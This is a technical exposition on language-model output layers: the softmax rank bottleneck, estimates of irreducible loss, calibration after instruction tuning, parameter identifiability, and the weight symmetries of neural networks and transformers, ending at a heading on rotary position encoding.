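Take N contexts and V tokens, and let the embeddings have dimension d. Put the embeddings in the rows of an N×d matrix H and the unembeddings in the rows of a V×d matrix W. The logits then form the N×V matrix HWᵀ. Each of its rows is a combination of the same d rows of Wᵀ, so its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is at most d. To turn logits into log-probabilities, softmax subtracts one number from each row, the logarithm of the total of the exponentials. The subtracted matrix has rank 1, so the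 log-probability matrix has rank at most d + 1. If the matrix of true log-probabilities has a higher rank than that, the model must be wrong in at least one context. (Yang and colleagues assume that no true probability is exactly zero.)

This example has three equally common contexts and three tokens, X, Y and Z. The last column shows the best approximation with d = 1.

| Context | True probabilities of X, Y, Z | Best model with d = 1 |
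|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.75, 0.20, 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 0.05, 0.20, 0.75 |

With d = 1, each unembedding is a single number, and each logit is that number times the embedding. The token whose unembedding lies between the other two can never have the highest logit. Here that token is Y, and the best the model can do in context 2 is give all three tokens equal probability. The average KL divergence is about 0.19 nats, and neither more data nor more layers would reduce it. The true log-probability matrix has rank 3, while a model with d = 1 can only produce a matrix of rank 2 or less.

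With d = 2, the model can fit the table exactly. The three unembeddings go at the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the origin, and each context's embedding points towards the corner of its most likely token. Any number of tokens can likewise be placed on a circle so that each is the most likely in some context. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that two dimensions are enough to match the most likely token's correct probability to any precision, for any vocabulary size.

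The other probabilities can still be wrong. Suppose four tokens lie on a circle in the order P, Q, R, S, and in some context the true probabilities of P and R are each almost one half. Whenever P and R have equal logits, at least one of Q and S has a logit at least as high, because the line from P to R crosses the line from Q to S. P and R can therefore each get a probability of at most one third. Rearranging the tokens would fix this context, but with d = 2 no arrangement works for every pair.

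### Output layers in trained language models

Whether the bottleneck matters in practice depends on the rank of real text, which Yang and colleagues conjectured is high. They observed that "north" often precedes "Korea" in an article on international politics but rarely in a textbook on American history. They argued that a few hundred basic patterns are unlikely to capture all such dependence on context. Their model replaced the single softmax with a weighted average of several, which removes the limit because the logarithm of a sum can have any rank. On a standard corpus of news text, this reduced the perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy) from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters, a gain of about 0.05 nats per token. This is consistent with the conjecture, but a mixture might also help for other reasons.

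More recent evidence suggests that the rank limit is not the main obstacle. In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) counted which tokens followed each of about 84,000 contexts in a training corpus. These counts give the empirical next-token distribution, which would minimise the training loss if the family were unrestricted. Izzo then fitted a free embedding vector for each context and an unembedding vector for each token, both with 2,560 dimensions, the width of a 2.8-billion-parameter model. This low-rank fit came far closer to the counts than even the largest trained model, which has 12 billion parameters. However, the fit had an easier task, because it had to match only 84,000 contexts, while training involves about 300 billion predictions. It is still unknown whether the same rank would suffice for many more contexts.

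Godey and Artzi argue that the output layer mainly hinders training. At each step, the loss gives a desired change for each of the V logits, and backpropagation passes this signal through the output layer to an embedding with only d entries. In five model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen3, 95–99% of the signal's magnitude is lost there. The lost part consists of logit changes that no change in the embedding could produce, so the percentage alone doesn't show how much training slows down.

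Godey and Artzi tested the effect of the output layer's rank directly. They trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters with the same transformer and output layers whose ranks doubled from 32 to 4,096. The rank-4,096 model needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the rank-32 model had after 11 billion. A lower rank also restricts the distributions a model can express, so this experiment can't separate that restriction from the effect of rank on training.

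Low rank also appears where the architecture does not require it. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built a larger matrix, with a row for each opening text and a column for each pair of a continuation and a possible next token. Each entry is the logit of that token after the opening text followed by the continuation. The matrix's singular values give the strength of its independent components. In the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-7b, they found that the i-th largest singular value is roughly proportional to i^(−0.536).

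When the exponent's magnitude is above 0.5, a fixed rank gives any desired accuracy however large the matrix becomes. Below 0.5, the rank needed for high accuracy grows in proportion to the matrix's size. An untrained model had an exponent of 0.374, below this threshold, so the structure emerges in training. Golowich and colleagues also generated sensible continuations of a prompt by combining the model's logits on openings made of shuffled tokens. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) uses the low-rank structure to prove guarantees for learning a copy of such a model from queries. These results describe trained models, however, and text itself may have structure that the models fail to capture.

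### Estimating the entropy of text

A model's KL divergence from the truth is its cross-entropy minus the entropy of the source. Researchers can measure the cross-entropy of a language model on new text, but not the entropy. The usual substitute comes from scaling laws, which describe how the loss falls as models and data sets grow. A common form is

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers train many models, measure their losses and choose the five constants that fit best. As N and D grow, the last two terms vanish and only E remains, so E is known as the irreducible loss.

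Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used this formula in 2022 to plan their Chinchilla model, and estimated E at 1.69 nats per token. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues refitted it to data they had reconstructed from the paper's plots and got about 1.82. For a model with a loss of 2.00, the KL divergence would be 0.31 nats under the first estimate and 0.18 under the second.

Recent estimates are just as sensitive to such choices. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from publicly released models to an irreducible loss of 0.593 bits per byte, for predictions from at most 512 bytes of context. The lowest loss among the models in the same setting was 0.638, for Kimi-K2-Base, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had a loss of 0.682. The paper considers both 0.593 and 0.638 as possible values of the irreducible loss. The DeepSeek model's excess loss is 0.089 bits per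 byte under the first and 0.044 under the second, so even for a recent model, the estimate of excess loss is uncertain by a factor of two.

The fitted constant, or floor, is uncertain because it is an extrapolation to models that nobody has trained. Suppose three models, each ten times larger than the last, have losses of 3.00, 2.60 and 2.36. The second improvement is 0.6 times the first, and if that ratio holds, the loss will approach 2.00. If the third loss were 2.35, the same calculation would give 1.93, and if it were 2.37, it would give 2.06. The estimated floor also depends on the other fitted constants. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) fits a floor of 0.607 for text and interprets it as the conditional entropy of the data. The paper also refits the curve with a lower floor imposed, and every exponent falls, so the new fit attributes more of the remaining loss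 to a term that keeps declining slowly.

Even a perfect extrapolation would give the limit for only one way of building models. If every model in the fit sees only 512 bytes of context, the estimated floor includes uncertainty that a longer context would remove. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) measures how the loss falls as models see more preceding tokens. Each measured loss is an upper bound on the conditional entropy given that much context, because cross-entropy can't be lower than entropy. For short contexts, different architectures converge to the same curve, which suggests that the curve is a property of the text. For long contexts, there is no such agreement. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that entropy estimates for text converge extremely slowly, so the trend observed at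 finite lengths may not continue at greater lengths. The firmest figure available is therefore the best loss that any model has achieved on new text, which is only an upper bound on the entropy.

### Sources with a known distribution

If researchers define the data source themselves, they know its entropy, so they can compute the KL divergence exactly and see whether a failure comes from the function family or from training. In Godey and Artzi's source, SpamLang, each sequence is a single symbol, chosen at random from V symbols and repeated. After the first symbol, the entropy is zero, so the whole loss is KL divergence. If a model gives the correct symbol a probability of 0.9, the divergence is 0.105 nats per token.

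A transformer with embeddings of dimension 2 or more can represent this language almost perfectly for any V. Godey and Artzi trained one with dimension 576 and 106 million parameters (not counting token vectors) on 41 million tokens. With 16,384 symbols, the model repeated its starting symbol correctly in the sample they show. With 131,072, it failed at every learning rate they tried. The approximation error is practically zero, so the excess loss comes from training. It is less certain how much of that loss comes from the output layer, because the rarity of the symbols may account for part of the failure. Each symbol in the largest vocabulary appears about 300 times in the data, but always in long runs, so it appears in far fewer separate sequences.

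A training corpus is also a known source, because its next-token frequencies can be counted exactly. Izzo compared these frequencies with the predictions of the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters and a public training set. The comparison used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. The distance was at most 0.0056 for a fifth of the contexts, many of which were fragments of templates and computer code with only one possible continuation. Almost all long contexts occur only once in the corpus, so Izzo deliberately included many strings that recur. The proportion therefore does not apply to ordinary text.

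At the other extreme, many contexts had a distance close to 1, and most of these occur only once or twice in the corpus. The phrase "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" occurs once, so the corpus gives a probability of 1 to the word that followed it. The 12-billion-parameter model spread its probability over hundreds of words, which is surely closer to the true distribution of English. A large distance from the corpus is not an error in such cases, because a model that matched the corpus exactly would be a worse model of English.

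Some failures involve frequent contexts with many possible continuations. Among contexts that occur at least 10,000 times, the model's predictions tended to be further from the counts when the continuations had higher entropy (correlation 0.81). For example, one line of code that declares a text variable occurs 14,151 times, but the model's next-token predictions were 0.79 away from the counts. Longer contexts gave better results, and Izzo suggests that longer contexts let a transformer express more distributions.

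A simpler reason may be that Pythia models are rarely trained to predict from a short string alone. They are trained on windows of about 2,000 tokens, and a short string is the entire input only when it opens a window. For the line of code, this would happen about seven times. Elsewhere, the input also includes the preceding text. Izzo also compared training runs that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. The larger models' predictions were closer to each other than to the corpus, so most of their discrepancy is systematic.

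### What a low average loss can hide

An average KL divergence of 0.01 nats could mean 0.01 on every input, or 10 on one input in a thousand and zero on the rest.

Errors on rare outputs are even easier to miss. Suppose an output has a true probability of 1 in 10,000, and the model gives it a probability of 1 in a million while keeping the other outputs in proportion. The model is wrong by a factor of 100, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0004 nats. If the two probabilities are swapped, the model produces the output 100 times too often, and the divergence is only about 0.0001 nats. Both divergences are too small for any scaling-law fit to detect.

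A small KL divergence does limit absolute errors. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, states that total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), so a divergence of 0.0004 nats rules out an error of more than about 0.014 in the probability of any event. This is reassuring for common events. It is of little use for a rare and harmful output, whose true probability is much smaller than 0.014. (Whether similar predictions also imply similar internal representations is a separate question.)

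### Calibration before and after post-training

Since q is unknown, researchers often test for calibration, a weaker property than matching q. A model is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 0.7 happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. To measure calibration, researchers group predictions by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error (ECE).

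A model that matches q on every input is calibrated, but a calibrated model may not match q. Suppose half of all emails come from a source whose messages are spam 90% of the time, and half from one whose messages are spam 50% of the time. A model that ignores the source and always predicts a 70% chance of spam is perfectly calibrated, because 70% of all the emails are spam. Its average KL divergence from q is still 0.10 nats. Calibration tests of language models are usually weaker still, since they check only the probability of the model's chosen answer, not how the model divides the rest among the other answers.

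Language models tend to be reasonably well calibrated after pretraining, but post-training often makes their calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. On average, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1%. Presenting the questions in the usual chat format brought the total increase in ECE to 15.8%.

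The type of post-training affects calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of the model Mistral-7B. The base version and one trained by cross-entropy on example conversations were fairly well calibrated. The third, trained further with Direct Preference Optimization, a method that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was significantly miscalibrated. This would be expected in theory, since the true distribution minimises cross-entropy, whereas reward and preference training have a different target. However, base models were systematically underconfident when they reasoned step by step before answering.

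Instruction tuning sometimes improves calibration. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tests eight pairs of models on classifying users' requests. Instruction tuning made calibration worse in five pairs and better in three. For Qwen2.5-3B, the ECE fell from 0.220 to 0.085. The study measures confidence by the probability of the exact text the model generates. A base model may spread its probability over several wordings of the same answer, which could explain part of the improvement. The evidence therefore supports a common tendency for instruction tuning to worsen calibration, mostly in small open models, rather than a general law.

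*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes part of the problem to how developers score answers. Most benchmarks give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore averages 0.3 points by guessing and zero by admitting uncertainty. If a wrong answer scored −1, guessing would average −0.4 points, and abstaining would score higher.

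## What it means for predictions to determine parameters

Measuring how close a language model comes to q is difficult because nobody knows q. Identifiability is a separate question that arises even when the distribution is known exactly. Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, asked what a researcher could infer about the mechanism behind some data from exact knowledge of the data's distribution. If a researcher can't answer a question from the exact distribution, no sample will be large enough to answer it. For this reason, Lewbel (2018) places identification logically before estimation in *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of more than two dozen related terms in econometrics.

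### The definition and the general test

A parameter setting θ₀ is identifiable if no other allowed setting gives the same conditional distribution:

if p(y|x,θ) = p(y|x,θ₀) for all x and y, then θ = θ₀

If this holds for every θ₀, the parameter map is one-to-one and the whole family is identifiable. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in *identification*, an article for a dictionary of economics, extend the definition to any function g of the parameters. The function is identifiable if

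p(y|x,θ) = p(y|x,θ′) for all x and y implies g(θ) = g(θ′)

Here g can be a number, such as the product of two weights, or the answer to a yes/no question about the network. A property of the weights can be inferred from the network's function only if it is constant on the equivalence class. If two settings give the same predictions but different values of g, then g cannot be inferred.

In the two-weight network sigmoid(a·b·x), the result can depend on the class.

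| Property | When ab = 6 | When ab = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The product ab | Determined: 6 | Determined: 0 |
| The value of a | Not determined | Not determined |
| Whether a is zero | Determined: no | Not determined |

All settings in a class share the same distribution, so whether a property is identifiable within the class depends only on that distribution. Koopmans and Reiersol concluded that data can, in principle, provide evidence about identifiability. For example, enough data could rule out ab = 0, and then we would know that a is not zero.

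*Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (Konda, 2026) applies the test to attention, in which a transformer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors. In each layer, a score matrix determines the weights of the average. Suppose three such layers process two tokens, and the second score matrix is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns reverses the sign of every entry. The second layer then gives both tokens the same vector. Any weighted average of two identical vectors is that same vector, so the third score matrix has no effect, and input-output tests can't show even whether it is zero. Unlike Konda's model, ordinary transformers add each layer's input back to its output, which can keep the tokens' vectors different.

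### Weaker kinds of identifiability

The definition above is often called global identifiability, because it compares θ₀ with every other allowed setting. Local identifiability requires only that no other setting in a small neighbourhood of θ₀ gives the same distribution. An econometric note, *Identification in Parametric Models* (2022), illustrates the difference with a normal distribution that has variance 1 and mean θ². The values θ = 1 and θ = −1 give the same distribution, but no other value near either one does. Every value of θ is locally identifiable, but only θ = 0 is globally identifiable.

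Generic identifiability allows exceptions, as long as they have zero volume in the parameter space. Statisticians had long used certain mixture models for data with many yes/no variables, for example to classify bacteria, although the parameters were known not to be strictly identifiable. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) resolved this apparent contradiction by proving that, with enough observed variables, the exceptions have zero volume if relabeling the groups is ignored. An exception occurs, for instance, when two groups have identical distributions, because the data then can't determine how many individuals belong to each.

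Partial identification means that the distribution narrows down a parameter without fixing it. If ab = 6 and neither weight can exceed 3 in size, then a must lie between 2 and 3 or between −3 and −2.

Finally, a model can be identifiable up to an equivalence relation. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) defines this to mean that the relation holds between any two settings that give the same distribution. When the product ab is nonzero, the two-weight network is identifiable up to rescaling, because any two settings with the same product are related by multiplying a by some number c and dividing b by c. This fails on the crossed lines, where the product is zero, because no c turns (0, 5) into (5, 0).

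*ICE-BeeM* (2020) points out that identifiability up to a relation is informative only if the relation is narrow. Every model is trivially identifiable up to the relation "gives the same distribution". A useful result specifies how parameters that give the same distribution can differ, such as by reordering or rescaling, so that researchers can tell which properties those parameters share.

### The Fisher-rank criterion

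Comparing θ₀ with every other setting is rarely practical, but local identifiability often has a simpler test. The Fisher information matrix is

I(θ) = E[s·sᵀ], where s is the gradient of ln p(y|x,θ) with respect to θ

The average in the Fisher information matrix I(θ) is over inputs x and over outputs y drawn from the model. For a small change δ in the parameters, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately ½·δᵀI(θ)δ. If I(θ) is invertible, this expression is positive for every nonzero δ, so every sufficiently small nonzero change alters the predictions.

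Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, proved that under weak regularity conditions a setting is locally identifiable if and only if this matrix is invertible. The conditions include that the set of possible outputs is the same for all parameters, the log-probability is continuously differentiable, and the matrix has constant rank in some neighbourhood of the setting. The "only if" part needs constant rank because a matrix that is not invertible at the setting is then not invertible at any nearby point. Each of these points has a direction with zero information, and following these directions traces a curve on which the predictions never change.

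For the two-weight network, let p₁ = sigmoid(abx). The slope of the log-probability with respect to the logit is y − p₁. The logit abx has slope bx with respect to a and slope ax with respect to b, so

s = (y − p₁)·x·(b, a)

The average of (y − p₁)² at a given x is p₁(1 − p₁). The Fisher matrix is therefore k times the matrix with rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²), where k is the average of x²p₁(1 − p₁). Its determinant is

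k²·(b²·a² − ab·ab) = 0

so the matrix is never invertible. Multiplying it by the vector (a, −b) gives zero, because b²·a − ab·b = 0 and ab·a − a²·b = 0. This is the free direction, and it points along the hyperbola.

At (2, 3), with all inputs equal to 0.5, k is about 0.0113. A step of (0.03, 0.02) changes the product from 6 to about 6.13, and the KL divergence is about 0.0001 nats. A step of the same length in the free direction, (0.02, −0.03), gives a product of 5.9994 and a divergence of about 2 billionths of a nat. This divergence isn't zero because a straight step moves slightly off the curve.

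Away from the origin the rank is 1 everywhere (provided x is not always 0), so Rothenberg's criterion applies and shows that no setting there is locally identifiable. At the origin every entry of the matrix is zero, so the rank is 0. The criterion doesn't apply there because the rank is 1 at points arbitrarily close by. The origin is not locally identifiable either, because the weights can move along either axis without changing the predictions. Moving in any other direction does change them. For example, moving to (t, t) changes the product from 0 to t².

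The Fisher matrix can be zero even at an identifiable setting. The normal distribution with mean θ² and variance 1 has Fisher information 4θ², which is zero at θ = 0, the only globally identifiable value. But θ is still hard to estimate there. After 10,000 observations, the standard error of the mean is 0.01, the same as the mean when θ = ±0.1. Reducing the uncertainty in θ tenfold takes 10,000 times as much data, compared with 100 times for an ordinary parameter. At such points, the learning coefficient, which measures how the volume of near-optimal settings shrinks, is more informative than the Fisher matrix.

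Global identifiability is harder to establish. According to *Rothenberg (1971)*, a set of notes on Rothenberg's paper, one result covers exponential families in which each parameter multiplies a fixed function of the data. In these families, every parameter setting is globally identifiable if the Fisher matrix is invertible throughout a convex set containing all the allowed parameters. The result does not cover the weights in a network's hidden layers, because they do not enter the log-probability in this way.

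### Swapped labels, duplicated inputs and weak effects

Suppose 30% of the data come from a normal distribution with mean −1 and 70% from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. If we label these components 1 and 2, swapping the labels changes the parameter list but not the mixture. The two settings are far apart, so each is locally but not globally identifiable. The mixture determines the mean of the larger component but not the mean of component 1, which depends on the labeling. With r distinct components, at least r! settings give the same mixture, which for ten components is at least 3,628,800.

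Listing the lower mean first removes this ambiguity without excluding any mixture. Setting b = 1 in the two-weight network does the same, because a can still produce every product. Requiring a = b, however, would rule out all negative products. Koopmans and Reiersol warned researchers not to choose such restrictions merely to make a parameter identifiable, since a restriction that excludes distributions is a claim about the world and needs evidence.

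In other cases the redundancy comes from the inputs. Suppose a linear regression predicts house prices from floor area, and a clerical error has put the area in two columns:

price = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + noise, with x₁ = x₂ for every house

If the true sum of the coefficients is 5, then (2, 3), (5, 0) and (100, −95) all give the same predictions for these houses. Dufour and Hsiao give the general rule that a combination cᵀβ of the coefficients is identifiable exactly when c = XᵀXd for some vector d, where X is the table of inputs. Here all four entries of XᵀX are equal, so only multiples of β₁ + β₂ are identifiable.

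Inputs with different numbers in the two columns would let us determine each coefficient, but more houses of the same kind would not. Whether a parameter is identifiable therefore depends on which inputs we assume we can observe. The coefficients are identifiable from the function on all pairs (x₁, x₂), but not from its values where x₁ = x₂. In the two-weight network, no input can separate a from b.

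A parameter can also be identifiable and have almost no effect on the predictions. Consider a yes/no classifier with logit cx/1000, where x is always 1 or −1. Different values of c always give different probabilities, so c is globally identifiable. But when c is near 0, each example provides Fisher information of only 0.00000025 about c, so estimating c with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 400 million examples.

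Konda found much weaker effects in a three-layer attention network with 96 weights. In theory, near the chosen setting, there are 52 independent directions in which changing the weights changes the outputs, and 44 in which it doesn't. A calculation in ordinary computer arithmetic, with a standard cutoff for small numbers, found only 40 of the 52. The other 12, all associated with the last layer, appeared when the calculation used 120 digits, so a negligible measured effect doesn't prove that a direction is redundant. In a separate test with only one unknown weight, increasing the noise in the output from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁷ raised the typical error in the estimated weight from 0.5% to 131%. Konda deliberately chose settings near a point where the attention scores vanish, so these results don't show how common such weak effects are in trained models.

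### Problems that resemble non-identifiability

Having too little data can look like non-identifiability, because different functions can fit the same training examples. More data can distinguish those functions, but it can't distinguish two parameter settings in the same equivalence class.

Counting parameters is also unreliable. Allman and colleagues describe a model, due to Goodman, with three hidden groups and four yes/no variables. It has 14 parameters, fewer than the 15 free probabilities in a general distribution over the 16 possible combinations of answers. But infinitely many parameter settings typically give the same distribution, because the distributions that the model can produce form a set of only 13 dimensions.

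Whether a model is misspecified doesn't determine whether its best parameters are unique. An exponential distribution fitted to data that aren't exponential still has a unique best rate, while the two-weight network has infinitely many best settings even when it can match the true distribution exactly.

A minimum is flat if the loss rises slowly as the weights move away from it. The classifier with logit cx/1000 has a very flat but unique minimum. In the mixture with swapped labels, both minima can be sharp. Flatness can also vary between weights that give identical predictions. When the true product is 6, the curvature of the expected loss in its steepest direction is 13k at (2, 3) and 37k at (1, 6). The function the network computes therefore doesn't determine the curvature.

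### Agreement between runs and agreement with hidden factors

*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two easily confused meanings of "identifiable" for internal representations. Let f_θ(x) be the vector that a network with weights θ computes for input x at some layer, and let H be a group of permitted conversions between representations, such as rotations.

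Statistical identifiability means that ideal training runs agree with each other. For any two settings θ and θ′ that minimise the expected loss, some conversion h in H must satisfy

‖f_θ − h(f_θ′)‖ ≤ ε

where ε is the permitted error, and the inequality must hold for all inputs except a set of zero probability. With ε = 0, the representations must match exactly after conversion. Structural identifiability means that the representations match the hidden factors u(x) that generated the data. For every minimiser θ, some h in H must satisfy

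‖h(f_θ) − u‖ ≤ ε

Suppose the data are pictures of a white square that varies in position and size, and every training run learns two numbers, position plus size and position minus size. Let H be the set of transformations ignored when comparing representations. If H contains only reorderings and sign changes, the runs agree perfectly, but none recovers position and size as separate coordinates. If H contains all invertible linear maps, the runs do recover them, because half the sum of the two numbers is the position and half the difference is the size. A claim that a representation is identifiable must therefore specify H.

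Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability when there is a limit to how much the conversions can stretch distances. If the conversions are rotations, and two runs can each be rotated to within 0.1 of the hidden factors, then one run can be rotated to within 0.2 of the other. The converse is false. In an example from Nelson and colleagues, every run of a linear regression fitted to a curved relationship finds the same best straight line, but that line is not the true relationship.

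They trace the structural sense back to Koopmans and Reiersol, who assumed that the model contained the mechanism that generated the data. *On Structural Identifiability* (1970) uses "structural identifiability" in another, older sense, for recovering the internal couplings of a system from measurements of its inputs and outputs. For a neural network, that would be a question about its own weights rather than the factors behind its training data.

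Nelson and colleagues also tested each kind of agreement. For two training runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the best linear conversion between their representations left an average error of 13.1% of the diameter of the representation space, while the best reordering of coordinates left 21.9%. These figures are only indirect evidence about the definition, because real training does not reach an exact minimum.

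Researchers tested the structural question on four image data sets with known factors, such as an object's shape and colour. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, and applied independent component analysis, which looks for coordinates that are as statistically independent as possible. An average score for how well each coordinate isolates one factor rose from 0.39 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect. Computing the score requires knowing the true factors. Ordinary text has no agreed list of factors, so it is much easier to measure whether two language models agree with each other than whether either has found the factors behind the text.

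## Weight changes that leave every output unchanged

Rescaling the two-weight network changes its weights but not its predictions, and larger networks allow many changes of this kind. A symmetry is an invertible transformation T of the weights for which

p(y|x,T(θ)) = p(y|x,θ) for every θ, x and y

Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey the known symmetries in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. Applying two symmetries in a row or reversing one gives another symmetry, so the symmetries form a mathematical group. Each symmetry takes a weight setting to one in the same equivalence class, though the class may also contain settings that no standard symmetry reaches.

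### One hidden layer

Most symmetries change what one layer computes and undo the change in the next. Take a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = W₂σ(z) + b₂, with z = W₁x + b₁

where σ is the activation function. If we multiply W₁ and b₁ by an invertible matrix G, the hidden layer computes σ(Gz) instead of σ(z). Suppose that σ(Gz) = Hσ(z) for some invertible matrix H. Replacing W₂ with W₂H⁻¹ then restores the original output. The symmetries of such a network therefore depend on which matrices can pass through its activation function.

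If there is no activation function, every invertible matrix can:

W₂G⁻¹(GW₁x + Gb₁) = W₂(W₁x + b₁)

With h hidden values, G has h² adjustable entries, so the weights can move in h² independent directions without changing the output. Purely linear pairs are common in practice. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular fine-tuning method, developers freeze a weight matrix and add to it the product of two thin matrices, U and V, which they train. Since (UG⁻¹)(GV) = UV, a rank-8 adapter has 64 redundant directions.

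An activation function blocks most of these matrices. Reordering the neurons still works as long as they all use the same function. (A neuron here means a hidden unit with its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights.) For a permutation matrix P,

W₂P⁻¹σ(Pz) = W₂P⁻¹Pσ(z) = W₂σ(z)

The output is a sum with one term per neuron, so all h! orderings of a layer's h neurons give the same output.

Some activation functions also allow changes to a single neuron. Let a be its outgoing weight and z its input, including the bias. The hyperbolic tangent is an odd function, so we can flip the sign of everything going into the neuron and everything coming out:

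(−a)·tanh(−z) = a·tanh(z)

Three tanh neurons have 8 sign patterns and 6 orderings, so there are generally 48 settings that compute the same function.

A ReLU neuron computes max(0, z). For any positive number c,

(a/c)·max(0, cz) = a·max(0, z)

Each neuron can have its own c, so a layer of h ReLU neurons gives h independent directions in which the weights can vary continuously without changing any output. With squared ReLU, the outgoing weight must be divided by c² instead.

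Many language models use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that does not allow rescaling. Doubling its input from 1 to 2 more than doubles its output, from about 0.84 to about 1.95. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) lists which parts of a transformer allow exact rescaling, and excludes GELU layers for this reason. SwiGLU, a newer design, multiplies two hidden values for each neuron. The path that computes one value is linear and allows rescaling, but the other path contains the activation function and does not.

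At the output, softmax allows a change that needs no compensation elsewhere. Let h be the embedding of some context and uᵢ the unembedding of token i. If we add the same vector v to every unembedding, the logits become

(uᵢ + v)·h = uᵢ·h + v·h

The extra term is the same for every token, so the probabilities don't change. Batch normalisation standardises each hidden value across a group of examples, so multiplying all the incoming weights of a neuron just before this step by a positive number also leaves the output unchanged.

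### A two-neuron example

Our example is a yes/no classifier with two input numbers, two ReLU neurons, and no output bias. We swap the neurons, then multiply the incoming weights and bias of the new second neuron by 4 and divide its outgoing weight by 4. The table shows the calculations for the original and transformed networks at the input (2, 1).

| Neuron | Incoming weights | Bias | Hidden value | Outgoing weight | Contribution to logit |
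|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1 | (1, 2) | −1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Original 2 | (3, −1) | −3 | 2 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Transformed 1 | (3, −1) | −3 | 2 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Transformed 2 | (4, 8) | −4 | 12 | 0.25 | 3 |

Both versions have a logit of 2 and give y = 1 a probability of about 0.88. They agree at every other input too. At (0, 0), for example, all the neurons output 0 and both versions predict 0.5.

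The factor has to be positive. With −4 instead of 4, the second transformed neuron would receive −12 and output 0, so the logit would be −1 and the probability would fall to 0.27.

This network has eight weights. Each neuron has its own scaling factor, so the equivalence class has two continuous directions, which form a surface. Swapping the neurons gives a second, separate copy of that surface.

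### Symmetries of a transformer

Each layer of a transformer has an attention block and an MLP, which is a network with one hidden layer that processes each token's vector separately. The attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. From each token's vector x, a head computes a query q = W_Q x, a key k = W_K x and a value v = W_V x. It scores one token against another by taking the inner product of the first token's query with the second token's key and dividing by a constant. Softmax turns each token's scores into attention weights. The head averages the values with these weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O.

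Queries and keys affect the output only through their inner products. We can therefore replace W_Q with MW_Q and W_K with M⁻ᵀW_K, where M is any invertible matrix and M⁻ᵀ is the inverse of its transpose:

(Mq)·(M⁻ᵀk) = qᵀMᵀM⁻ᵀk = q·k

Values and outputs form a purely linear pair. Multiplying every value by a matrix N multiplies their weighted average by N as well, so we can replace W_V with NW_V and W_O with W_O N⁻¹:

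W_O N⁻¹NW_V = W_O W_V

We must change the biases on the queries, keys and values in the same way as their matrices. The block adds up the outputs of its heads, so we can also reorder the heads without changing the result, as long as each head keeps its four matrices. We can reorder the neurons in the MLP as in any hidden layer.

One more symmetry involves the whole model. The residual stream is the vector that each token carries from layer to layer. Every block reads from it and adds its own output to it. Let R be an orthogonal matrix, which is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. We multiply the vectors that enter the first layer by R, and make these changes throughout the model:

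- A matrix W_in that reads from the stream becomes W_in Rᵀ.
- A matrix W_out that writes to the stream becomes RW_out, and its bias b becomes Rb.
- Each unembedding u becomes Ru.

The main obstacle is the normalisation step before each block. In its simplest form, called RMSNorm, it divides the vector by its length, up to a constant. Rotations preserve length, so norm(Rx) = R·norm(x), and a matrix that reads from the stream gets

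W_in Rᵀ·norm(Rx) = W_in RᵀR·norm(x) = W_in·norm(x)

The final logits are the same because (Ru)·(Rh) = u·h. A general invertible matrix would not work because it stretches some vectors more than others. All the layers need the same R, since each one adds its output to the outputs of earlier layers.

In most models, the normalisation step also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. Scaling coordinates by different amounts and then rotating is not the same as rotating first, so we have to move the scales out of the normalisation step before we can rotate. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) show how to move them into the next weight matrix, W_in, which becomes W_in·diag(s), where s is the list of scales. LayerNorm, an older form of normalisation, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. They move this subtraction into the matrices that write to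 the stream. Neither change affects the output, and together they turn a LayerNorm model into an RMSNorm model that we can rotate freely.

### Rotary position encoding and grouped queries

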